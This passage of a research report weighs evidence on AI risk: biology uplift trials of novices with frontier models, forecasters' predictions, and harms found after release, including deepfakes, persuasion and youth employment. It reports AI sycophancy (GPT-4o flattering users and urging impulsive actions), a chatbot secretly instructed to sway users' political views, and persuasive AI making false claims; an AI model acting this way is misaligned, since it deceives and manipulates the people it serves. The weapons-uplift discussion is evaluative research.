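Many of these trials concern biology, where developers can no longer reassure people by showing that their models do worse than experts on ordinary tests. Luca Righetti of METR notes that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Righetti then helped run a trial to test whether novices could use this kind of knowledge to do laboratory work.

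### Active Site's laboratory trial

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, report a trial that the research non-profit Active Site ran from June to August 2025. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They attended up to 39 four-hour laboratory sessions over eight weeks. The organisers randomly assigned 77 of them to a group with the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which ran without their safety classifiers. The other 76 had only the internet, and the organisers blocked chatbots and AI search summaries on their devices.

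The participants attempted five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they used can't reproduce by itself. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Participants got safety training, a fully equipped laboratory and a goal for each task, but no instructions. They had to find a method themselves and pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The scientists who assessed their samples didn't know who had used AI.

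Before the trial began, the researchers registered completion of all three core tasks as their main outcome. Four people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). The trial found no significant benefit from AI (P = 0.759).

The results for single tasks look better for AI. The percentages below come from Active Site's summary for general readers, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

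| Task | Succeeded with AI | Succeeded with internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |

The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 smaller steps tracked. None of the differences on whole tasks was statistically significant among all participants. Growing cells came closest (P = 0.059), and the AI group succeeded at it about six days sooner on average. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the difference on this task was significant (79.7% against 62.5%). This result is weaker evidence than it looks, because it excludes everyone who dropped out and concerns one task picked from several.

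The researchers then combined all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they hadn't planned. They estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and that the probability that AI helps at all is about 86%. These results suggest that mid-2025 models probably helped novices a little.

### Why the null result doesn't show safety

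Only nine people completed the core tasks. If two more members of the AI group had finished, its success rate would have been 7.8%, higher than the control group's. For the main outcome alone, the 95% interval for the ratio of the AI group's success rate to the control group's runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it.

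The trial was too small because the tasks were much harder than its designers expected. They had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Given the control group's actual rate, Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. By a standard calculation, the trial would have needed roughly 300 people in each group, about four times as many as took part, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling.

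This limits how far the result should change anyone's mind. If an assessor thinks AI is equally likely to double a novice's odds or to do nothing, and she learns only that the trial found no significant effect, her belief in the doubling should fall from 50% to about 40%. If she had been considering a tripling instead, her belief in it should fall from 50% to about 22%.

Still, the trial is fairly good evidence against a very large effect. The pooled estimate makes it implausible that models made the average novice in the trial five or ten times as likely to succeed. Someone who knew only that models were outscoring virologists might have expected an effect that large.

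The average participant may differ from the attackers who matter. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded an image, although showing a model a photograph of a failed experiment may be useful. A determined attacker could also work for more than eight weeks or start with more training. On the other hand, the organisers supplied the equipment and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention, and participants did not have to combine the separate tasks into one project. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case.

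The control group's results are a little worrying in their own right. Five people with almost no experience completed all the core tasks with only the internet, and more than half of the group learned to grow cells, which the designers had expected to be hard without a teacher. Jia, Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, a 2026 article for the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, argue that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, so a lack of experience is weak protection. The results for growing cells support their argument, but only 12% of the control group managed to produce a virus, which is more reassuring. Restricting AI wouldn't remove this part of the risk, because it exists without AI.

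### Trials at a desk

Studies of written and computer-based work have found much larger effects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. They report that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this figure is a ratio of odds. Accuracy was about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it, or roughly three and a half times as high. Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

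The study is less rigorous than Active Site's. Ten people did all the written and multiple-choice problems, and they alternated between working with and without AI in a fixed, not random, order. Another 47 people with some programming experience did the coding problems, usually one each. Still, the effect is large enough that these weaknesses probably don't explain all of it.

The AI gave an advantage on all but one problem set. For that one, the organisers had handed every participant the key scientific paper. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed the need to search the literature, which is where AI would have helped most, though a mistake in the instructions also makes the result harder to interpret. On most of the problem sets with suitable data, the best model working alone did better than the novices it was assisting. The novices sometimes prevented a correct answer, which a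 benchmark can't show because it has no human user.

Before announcing Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic ran a trial in which it asked biologists with PhDs, but no weapons expertise, to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Twelve used the model with its safeguards removed, and six had only the internet. The AI group scored an average of 0.64 out of 1, and the control group scored 0.37. The difference was statistically significant despite the small sample.

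No participant produced a complete protocol. Graders checked each protocol at 18 points where a mistake would make the whole procedure fail. Protocols written with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 such mistakes, compared with 6.6 for those written with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had said in advance that it would consider an average below 1.8 notable.

The average number of mistakes can fall a long way before complete successes become common. If the 18 points were independent and equally difficult, a group averaging 6.6 mistakes would complete the protocol flawlessly about once in 3,700 attempts. A group averaging 4.3 would do so about once in 140, and a group averaging 1.8 about once in 7. The real points are surely neither independent nor equally difficult, but the pattern should be similar for any long procedure. Models can improve for years while almost nobody succeeds, and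 then another improvement of the same size can make success fairly common. A trial that counts only complete successes will therefore give little warning of the change, which is a good reason to record the intermediate steps, as Active Site did.

The largest recent study also evaluated only written plans. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports that Amazon tested an unreleased model with 527 people who had little or no relevant training. The participants planned imaginary attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Some had AI from the start, some never had it, and some wrote a plan without it and then revised the plan using it. Experts graded the plans without knowing which ones had involved AI.

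Gupta and colleagues decided in advance that an improvement would count as material only if it was statistically significant and covered at least a tenth of the grading scale. Only the radiological plans met these criteria, and the biological plans improved the least. Yet the experts rated the model's instruction as equal to an expert's in 19% to 69% of cases, depending on the type of weapon, so good instruction often didn't lead to a materially better plan.

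Amazon then trained the model further, updated its content filters and repeated the test, and the model no longer exceeded the criteria. This is a good use of a trial because the result came early enough to change what the company released. Nobody knows whether the original plans would have worked, since no ethical trial could let anyone carry them out.

### Knowledge and hands-on skill

The simplest explanation for these results is that AI supplies knowledge, but laboratory work also requires manual skill. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) concludes that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work. Responses from Active Site's participants partly support this view. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, presumably because a video can show how to handle a sample. Over the eight weeks, participants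 with AI came to think it less helpful, while those without it became surer that it would have helped them. Trained scientists may have a similar experience. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, describes a 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a great deal but it helps them less in the laboratory.

A lack of hands-on skill explains less of Active Site's result than it first seemed to. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans published *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a reanalysis by SecureBio and the research organisation RAND. They went through the AI group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for the DNA assembly task. Before doing anything by hand, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and a suitable method for joining them, which they could do entirely at a computer.

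Of the 60 people who requested materials, 31 made their last attempt with a plan that could not have worked. Their notebooks show that 27 used the wrong pieces of DNA and 4 used the right pieces with the wrong method. Of the other 29, 12 succeeded, or 41%. The original analysis had counted 56 of the 60 as requesting the right materials, which made clumsy laboratory work seem to be the main obstacle, since only 12 succeeded. But many of the 56 had requested both right and wrong pieces of DNA and then used the wrong ones.

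Of the 48 people who requested materials and failed, 31 were following a plan that couldn't have worked however well they carried it out. The models often gave them bad advice. If all 60 people who requested materials had started with a sound plan and 41% had succeeded, about 32% of the AI group would have completed the task instead of 16%. The figure would probably have been lower, because the people who found the right plan may also have been better in the laboratory.

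Lack of manual skill may hold novices back for years, but bad advice may disappear with the next model. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions. A null result that came partly from the models' mistakes is therefore weak evidence about later models.

The trials also don't show who gains most from AI. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more than complete novices, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. But several of the experts who tested Mythos Preview for Anthropic thought it was most helpful in the areas users knew least about. One of them cautioned that people may get this impression because they can't recognise errors outside their own field. A laboratory trial with trained biologists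 would help answer the question, but they are harder to recruit.

### What forecasters expected

The Forecasting Research Institute used the Active Site trial to test how well people predict. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). Before learning the results, the respondents forecast the share of each trial group that would complete all the core tasks.

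| Median forecast | With internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew the most about the work but made the least accurate forecasts of the three groups, and the biosecurity experts came second. The groups were small and the differences weren't statistically significant, so this is only modest evidence that a record of good forecasting predicts accuracy better than knowledge of the subject does.

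The table also shows that the virologists' main error was to greatly overestimate how well novices would do without AI. Perhaps people who have worked in laboratories for decades forget how hard they once found it. The virologists' median forecasts imply that AI would make success about 1.3 times as likely, close to the 1.4 that Active Site later estimated for a typical task, while the superforecasters' medians imply a doubling. (A ratio of two medians is a crude measure, because it isn't any one person's forecast.) Uplift matters more than the success rate for judging marginal risk, so the virologists' knowledge may have been more useful than their ranking suggests.

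The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. The median was 0.3%. Three months later, after learning the trial's results, 65 of them answered again, and the median fell to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and 9 raised them.

A small revision seems right, because completing laboratory tasks is only one step towards an outbreak and models released by 2028 will be much better than those of 2025. The estimate also covers accidents and attacks that involve no AI, so much of it would have remained even with no uplift at all. When Parry and colleagues asked forecasters about a future trial in which 25% of novices succeed with AI and 5% without, the forecasters' median estimate of the outbreak risk roughly doubled, to 0.7%.

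These estimates of outbreak risk are much less reliable than the forecasts of the trial, because hardly anything could show them to be wrong. If 2028 passes without an outbreak, that will fit an estimate of 0.2% about as well as one of 0.7%. The forecasters' initial estimates also varied enormously. A quarter of them put the risk at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more, at least 200 times as high. The median estimate among the 15 people who predicted the trial best moved from 0.18% to 0.10%, but their success in predicting how students would do in a laboratory doesn't show that they can judge outbreak risk.

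### Errors in both directions

Experts overestimated what AI could do in this trial, as did its designers. Hong and colleagues add that forecasters on average overestimate the effects that social science experiments will find, so part of the error may have had nothing to do with AI.

On benchmarks, however, forecasters have usually made the opposite error. Parry and colleagues note that models' scores have risen faster than most forecasters expected in the near term. The same person can easily underestimate how soon a model will answer expert questions and overestimate how much its answers will help a beginner. In a forecast of harm, these errors would partly cancel out, but they may not be the same size. An assessor therefore has to ask which quantity the experts were predicting and how well people have predicted it before, rather than simply discounting expert opinion. For many social harms,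 there is no such record. Predictions about election deepfakes, for instance, could not be checked until the elections had taken place.

The forecasters may also have overcorrected. After seeing the results, they predicted that 7% of the AI group would complete the core tasks if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. Half of the forecasts for 2026 lay between 6% and 7.5%, a range hardly wider than the difference one participant makes in a group of 77. The forecasters largely agreed, mostly because they had all seen the same noisy result and one another's answers. They didn't yet have the evidence from Rodriguez and colleagues that the models' mistakes had contributed to that result. If the 2026 models have mostly stopped making those mistakes, 7% looks too low.

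### Trials that end after the next release

Nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial of similar size with models from 2026. Righetti thinks a shortage of people who can run such a trial is a bigger obstacle than money. The Active Site trial took a team of four more than a year. He puts its cost at $1.9 million, which is within the range of well-known biology benchmarks, two of which cost an estimated $0.4 million and $2.9 million.

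Time is a harder problem, because a company usually has days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, while Active Site's participants needed eight weeks in the laboratory alone. Four new frontier models came out while the trial ran. Participants in the AI group got access to GPT-5 on day 28 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35, so the trial didn't measure a fixed set of models. Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026, about six months after the last session.

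Righetti therefore suggests separating trials from individual releases. Researchers would run a large trial about every six months and use it to check how to interpret the faster tests, which companies would keep using for each new model. If a trial found a serious effect, companies would tighten the safeguards on models already in use. He accepts that this works only if a release can be meaningfully reversed and the risk in the meantime is tolerable. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, so the trial would have to come before its release.

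Righetti also advises companies to build safeguards before a trial shows that they need them, because good filters take months to develop. Anthropic has gone further and added safeguards without waiting for a laboratory trial of its new models. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 fell short of its threshold for helping to create novel weapons, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 concluded that the underlying model could meaningfully help somebody with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. The company released the model to the public as Fable 5.1, with extra safeguards on biology, and gave only vetted users direct access to the less restricted Mythos 5.1.

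This is a sensible way to act on incomplete evidence, since the possible harm is so severe. But filters that block dangerous questions about biology also tend to block some innocent ones, and without a newer trial nobody can say how much uplift the filters prevent. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, encourages Anthropic to run more evaluations with human participants. The results could justify either stricter safeguards or letting biologists ask more.

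## What use revealed

Uplift trials measure what people can do with an AI system when researchers set them a task. Researchers can learn what people choose to do with it on their own, and what happens as a result, only after release. They often learn this slowly, because somebody has to notice a harm and connect it to the AI.

### How harm comes to light

Evidence of harm after release comes mainly from six sources.

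| Source of evidence | Usual delay | What it tends to miss | Who controls the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage data | Hours to weeks | What users do after the conversation, and all use of open-weight models on people's own computers | The developer |
| User complaints | Hours to days | Harm that users enjoy, don't notice or do to other people | Mostly the developer |
| Incident databases | Weeks to months | Harm that nobody reports publicly | The databases' editors |
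| Developers' misuse reports | Months | Misuse that the developer didn't detect or didn't publish | The developer |
| Lawsuits | Months to years | Victims who lack proof, money or a lawyer | The parties and the court |
| Population studies | Years | Small effects, and effects on everyone at once | Statistical agencies and payroll firms |

Developers get the quickest evidence because they can search users' conversations from the day before. But they have to know what to search for, and they can see what users typed but not what they did next. Bengio and colleagues cite security analyses by AI companies as evidence that attackers, including groups linked to states, use AI in cyber operations. A company can describe only the attackers it detected, however, so if it reports twice as many cases as last year, misuse may have doubled or detection may have improved.

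Complaints come in quickly, but only from people who know something is wrong. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people discuss policy with AI systems and with human persuaders, then checked the persuaders' claims. The share of false claims was almost unrelated to whether people felt their partner had "lied or made things up" (a correlation of 0.05). A company that relied on complaints would hear little about successful deception. It may also hear nothing from people who never use its product, such as a woman whose photograph a user turns into a sexual image.

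Public incident databases collect cases without recording how much use produced them. In *RiskLens*, Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026) collected incidents from one of these databases, AIAAIC. They found 346 for the 18 months to October 2024 and 1,688 for the next 20 months, a rise from about 19 a month to 84. AI may have become more harmful, more people may have used it, journalists may have become more interested in it, or the researchers may have collected the later cases more thoroughly. Bengio and colleagues similarly report that the harm from scams, blackmail and fake intimate images is well documented, but that systematic data on how common and how severe it is remain limited.

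How soon a harm becomes known depends a lot on whether a single case is enough to identify the cause. A transcript of a chatbot telling someone to stop taking their medicine is fairly good evidence by itself. But when a graduate can't find a job, her own history doesn't show whether AI was the reason, and only comparing large groups of people can help.

### The update that made ChatGPT flatter its users

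In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and it became sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company missed the problem. Automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally gave good results. The safety tests mostly covered harm by malicious users, but also included questions about topics such as suicide. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, which compares how people respond to a new version and the current one, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it.

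Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Several were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy. None of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy either. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of a few people's impressions. It released the update because trial users had responded well, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

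The A/B test failed, and adding more users wouldn't have fixed it. OpenAI judged the test partly by whether people gave replies a thumbs up or a thumbs down. The update had also added those ratings to the model's training, where they probably rewarded agreeable answers. People tend to like flattery, so a more flattering model could do better on the test, and more users would have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion. Economic models of beta testing usually assume that a larger test is more likely to reveal harm, which is true only if the developer measures something that gets worse when harm occurs.

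It is less clear that OpenAI should have trusted its testers. In hindsight they had noticed something important, but a vague feeling that a model is off is useful only if testers rarely have it about harmless updates. OpenAI gives no figures on that. The company has since said it will block a launch over such impressions even when the measurements look good. This is probably sensible for personality changes, since delaying one for a week harms users very little.

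OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. By Sunday, it could see the problem clearly from users' feedback and its own monitoring. That night, it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

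This is close to the most favourable case for learning by doing, since the fault was visible in the replies and OpenAI could undo the release. But use revealed the model's behaviour much more clearly than its effects. OpenAI says that the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, but in neither of its accounts does it estimate how many people acted on this or came to harm. Restoring the old version also didn't help anyone who had already quit a job or ended a marriage at the model's encouragement.

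OpenAI says it also learned that people had started to use ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice", which it hadn't seen as much even a year earlier. A test designed around the uses of 2024 would have given this use too little weight, even if all its measurements had been accurate.

### Emotional dependence and harm to minors

OpenAI had people studying the risk of emotional dependence before the GPT-4o update, but their work wasn't yet part of its pre-launch checks. The company had no estimate of how many users were at risk.

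In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that in a given week, 0.15% of ChatGPT's users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% showed heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users by then, so these percentages come to roughly 1.2 million, 560,000 and 1.2 million people. A trial with 10,000 users would have included about 15 people with signs of suicidal intent in a week, far too few to show whether a new model made them better or worse.

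These figures measure distress among ChatGPT's users, some of whom turned to it because they were already distressed, so they don't show how many people it has harmed. Suppose it makes things worse for 1% of the 1.2 million users with signs of suicidal intent and better for 2% (invented figures), harming 12,000 people and helping 24,000. If the percentages were reversed, OpenAI's count could still be 1.2 million. OpenAI also cautioned that with rates this low, small differences in measurement can change the numbers a lot. The company chose the categories and did the counting, and outsiders can't repeat the count without access to the conversations.

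Harm to minors became widely known through the courts. Character.AI, which lets users talk to chatbots that play invented characters, opened to the public in September 2022. A 14-year-old boy in Florida who had used it heavily died by suicide in February 2024. In October 2024, his mother sued the company, alleging that he had become dependent on one of its characters and that the company had failed to protect him. Other families also sued. In May 2025, a federal judge let most of the mother's case go ahead. In October 2025, a little over three years after it opened, Character.AI announced that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters.

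The delay is unsurprising, because a teenager who is attached to a chatbot has little reason to complain about it, and parents may not know the conversations exist. Parents who never find the conversations can't sue, so the number of lawsuits is a poor measure of how common the harm is.

A lawsuit can reveal months of conversations and the company's internal records about one case, but may still leave the cause undecided. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, which the families had also sued, agreed to settle several of the cases, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused the boy's death. OpenAI's figures cover hundreds of millions of people but don't show what happened to any of them. Even together, the two kinds of evidence don't show what share of distressed users a chatbot makes worse. To find out, researchers would have to follow similar people with and without access, and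 it would be hard to justify assigning vulnerable teenagers to a product that might endanger them.

Character.AI could still make a sensible decision about children from a handful of detailed cases, without knowing how common such harm was. Companion chatbots probably comfort some lonely teenagers, but a ban on open-ended chat for minors is easy to reverse, unlike the harm it aims to prevent.

### Deepfakes in the 2024 elections

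Before the 2024 elections, many people expected deepfakes (realistic fake images, recordings or videos made with AI) to mislead voters on a large scale. In January, the World Economic Forum published a survey in which about 1,500 experts ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years. Later that month, New Hampshire voters received calls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary.

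The year-end counts were small. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation about elections, politics and social topics that its fact-checkers had rated during major elections. The Alan Turing Institute, a British research body, found 16 AI fakes that had spread widely during the UK's general election, and 11 in the French and European elections combined. Narayanan and Kapoor examined 78 uses of AI in that year's elections that the magazine *Wired* had collected, and judged that half weren't meant to deceive. In Venezuela, for example, journalists used AI presenters to avoid government reprisals.

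Narayanan and Kapoor think this was because AI added little to what people could already do, or in this report's terms, because the marginal risk was low. Most of the deceptive examples would have been cheap to make without AI, by editing a video, hiring an impersonator or putting a false caption on a real photograph. They also argue that false stories spread because people want to believe them, so making more of them doesn't persuade many more people.

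Another possibility is that people heeded the warnings. OpenAI said that ChatGPT refused more than 250,000 requests for images of the candidates in the month before the American election. Some of those images would have been jokes, and anyone determined to make a fake could have used a less restricted image generator. The refusals may still have kept the total down, but they probably explain less of the result than the cheap alternatives do.

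The counts are incomplete too, because they include only fakes that somebody identified and miss most of what people sent in private messages. They also measure how much fake material there was, not its effect on votes. Still, to change a national result, a deepfake would probably have had to reach a great many people, and fact-checkers and opposing campaigns were looking for one. There is good evidence that deepfakes didn't transform the 2024 elections, but much weaker evidence that they did no harm. The experts' ranking is hard to score because it covered every kind of misinformation and gave no number that the year's events could have contradicted.

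### Whether AI persuasion changes the verdict

The deepfakes of 2024 were mostly things people looked at or listened to. Researchers have since found that AI is very persuasive in conversation, and the small number of fake videos in 2024 does not rule that out.

In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person, typically for 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. AI moved people's views 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than elite competitive debaters did, although the debaters had helped to choose the topics and had spent about eight paid hours preparing. None of the 275 people who acted as persuaders in the first two studies did better than the AI's average. In another experiment, people could give away part of a £1 bonus. Talking to professional fundraisers raised the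 average donation by about 7 pence compared with a conversation about something else, and talking to AI raised it by 21 pence.

AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can deliver. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to the length and speed of human messages, it made about 12 and did no better than the debaters, who by then had also received eight hours of coaching. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones.

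Most of the effect wore off. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversation, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. About four and a half months after the fundraising experiment, neither AI nor the fundraisers had any detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

The participants had agreed to a conversation and were paid for it, so these experiments measure the capability much better than they measure the harm. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to ordinary use. They built a chatbot and gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get to know it. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version with secret instructions to argue against their views on universal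 basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The rest used the ordinary version, and at the end some of them also had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 1 percentage point (95% interval −1.6 to 3.7), while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points.

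Many of the treated participants never received the covert message. The researchers had chosen basic income as its subject because it bears on everyday topics such as work and money, but it came up in only about 3.4% of these participants' conversations. After five weeks, two-thirds of them hadn't encountered the message. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page, but 40% of the treated participants still hadn't encountered it by the end.

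The message also had little effect on the people who received it. On a broader five-point measure of attitudes, covert persuasion moved the treated group by 0.05 points on average, while the open conversation moved people by 0.49, about ten times as much. The secret instructions raised the share of people who received a persuasive message by 51 percentage points. Dividing the average effect by that increase gives about 0.09 points for each person reached, roughly a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Missing people therefore reduced the effect by a factor of about two, and the message's weaker effect on those it reached reduced it by a factor of about five. By Velez and colleagues' own figures, the weakness of the message mattered more than the rarity of such conversations, which they emphasise.

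There are at least two reasons for that weakness. A typical covert conversation contained 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in the open one. The researchers also measured the open conversation's effect immediately, when it was strongest, whereas some of the covert messages were weeks old by the final survey. Among people who had a natural opening for the subject within a day of that survey, the estimated effect on those reached was about two-fifths of the open conversation's. That group was self-selected, so this is only weak evidence that fading explains part of the difference.

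Stronger instructions would also make the persuasion easier to notice. Even with these restrained instructions, treated participants were slightly more likely to say that the chatbot seemed biased, and slightly less willing to keep using it. But the researchers changed only the chatbot's instructions. A company could instead train a model to be more persuasive, and its users wouldn't know they were in a study.

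The two studies suggest that the reassuring conclusion about 2024 still holds for chatbots that insert politics into ordinary conversations. An effect of 1 point could decide a very close election, but only people who used that chatbot would be affected. If they made up 30% of voters, the overall shift would be about 0.3 points. Few people currently raise politics themselves. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for one week in September 2026, when about 0.51% of American conversations with its model Claude concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation.

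The verdict is less certain for AI that contacts voters directly. Political campaigns already send billions of text messages, and a campaign that uses AI to answer the replies doesn't have to wait for someone to mention politics. It still has to keep people talking long enough, which Hackenburg and colleagues think would be difficult without paying them. A field experiment with real campaign messages would provide much better evidence than either study for deciding whether to restrict this use.

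### Young people's jobs

ChatGPT became available in November 2022, and economists still disagree about whether AI has reduced the number of jobs for young people. Most studies estimate each occupation's exposure, meaning how many of its tasks AI could do, and compare highly exposed occupations, such as software development, with less exposed ones.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used records from ADP, an American payroll company, covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. It found no widespread loss of jobs. But by June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of the same age group in less exposed occupations. The gap had been 15% a year earlier.

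Employment in the more exposed group had fallen by about 11% since November 2022, not by 19%. In the less exposed group it had grown by about 10%. Dividing 0.89 by 1.10 gives 0.81, which is the 19% gap. Almost half of the gap comes from growth in the less exposed group.

The evidence that AI is the cause is fairly strong. Older workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap, which is evidence against any cause that would have hurt workers of all ages. The declines are concentrated where people use AI more to automate tasks than to assist with them, and the gap remains when technology firms are excluded. It also kept growing long after interest rates peaked. The researchers suggest that AI can replace textbook knowledge, which is most of what a new graduate has, more easily than knowledge from experience.

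There are also good reasons for doubt. The gap shrinks when the researchers account for education, and some of the differences between occupations began before ChatGPT. The gap is also larger in ADP's records than in national surveys, and the sample has too many large firms and exposed occupations to represent the whole economy. In a summary of the paper, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the researchers ask whether AI is causing these changes and reply, "We cannot yet answer that question definitively."

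Genre and Parpais, writing for the Banque de France, report that French firms the bank surveyed in early 2026 expected AI to have a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years. The firms were forecasting employment in general, so their answers don't show whether AI has already hurt young people's employment.

CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026) reports that Statistics Canada found "no broad evidence" that AI had substantially reduced hiring or led more people to leave or lose their jobs. For workers aged 15 to 29 in jobs with low exposure to AI, the hiring rate fell from 4% in the six months before November 2022 to 3.3% in the six months before August 2026. In jobs where AI could more easily replace people, it fell from 3.2% to 3%. Hardly anybody believes that AI protected young Canadians, as these numbers would imply if the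 difference between exposed and unexposed jobs measured its effect. More likely, something else hurt hiring in the less exposed jobs. Tahsin Mehdi, who co-wrote the study, mentions American tariffs, changes in immigration and rapid population growth. If other forces can produce such a gap in Canada, they could also have produced some of the opposite gap in the United States.

Whether the fall in hiring for coding jobs looks like an effect of AI depends on the starting date. The Canadian hiring rate in coding-intensive work fell from 2.5% to 1.9% over the same period, but it had been above 5% around 2020 and 2021, so firms may have hired too many people during the pandemic and then cut back.

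The studies contradict each other less than their headlines do. The American study counts people in jobs, while the Canadian figures count new hires, and their 15-to-29 age group includes many teenagers working in shops and restaurants. Findings from Canadian institutions also differ. The Bank of Canada found that since 2019, unemployed workers in highly exposed occupations had more trouble finding work than others, while the rates at which people lost or left jobs stayed about equal. That resembles the American pattern, although the starting date is three years before ChatGPT. *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Mehdi and Frenette, 2026) had earlier found that employment generally grew regardless of an occupation's exposure, and that it was unclear whether recent trends reflected AI or other changes in the economy.

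AI has probably reduced the hiring of young people in some American occupations, but the size of the reduction is very uncertain. Even the direction of the effect on young workers as a whole is unsettled. A firm estimate of the jobs lost wouldn't show whether AI had done more harm than good, because it would leave out what customers and other workers gained.

### When everyone uses the technology

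Wider use can help settle such disputes when a harm shows in individual cases, like ChatGPT's flattery, but it can make learning harder when an effect appears only in a comparison between users and non-users. In Gans's model of learning by doing, full adoption is certain to reveal a harm, which is a reasonable assumption for harms of the first kind.

Suppose that a share x of N similar people use a technology, and that chance alone decided which ones. Researchers estimate its effect by comparing the two groups' average outcomes. The standard error, which is the typical size of the error due to chance, is

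$$\text{standard error} = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{N\,x(1-x)}}$$

where σ measures how much outcomes vary from person to person. The error is smallest when half of the people use the technology. At 99% adoption it is five times as large, and at 100% there is nobody left to compare.

AI use isn't randomly assigned, and this is usually a bigger problem for comparisons than the size of the groups. Genre and Parpais found that two-thirds of French firms with 20 or more employees used generative AI at the start of 2026. The other third may be more old-fashioned or have less money, and would probably have hired differently anyway. Yet the French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026) says that studies can't determine AI's total effect on jobs, partly because firms' adoption is still modest. Adoption can be both widespread and modest because many firms use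 AI only a little, mainly in support functions. The comparison group is therefore shrinking before the effect is large enough to measure well.

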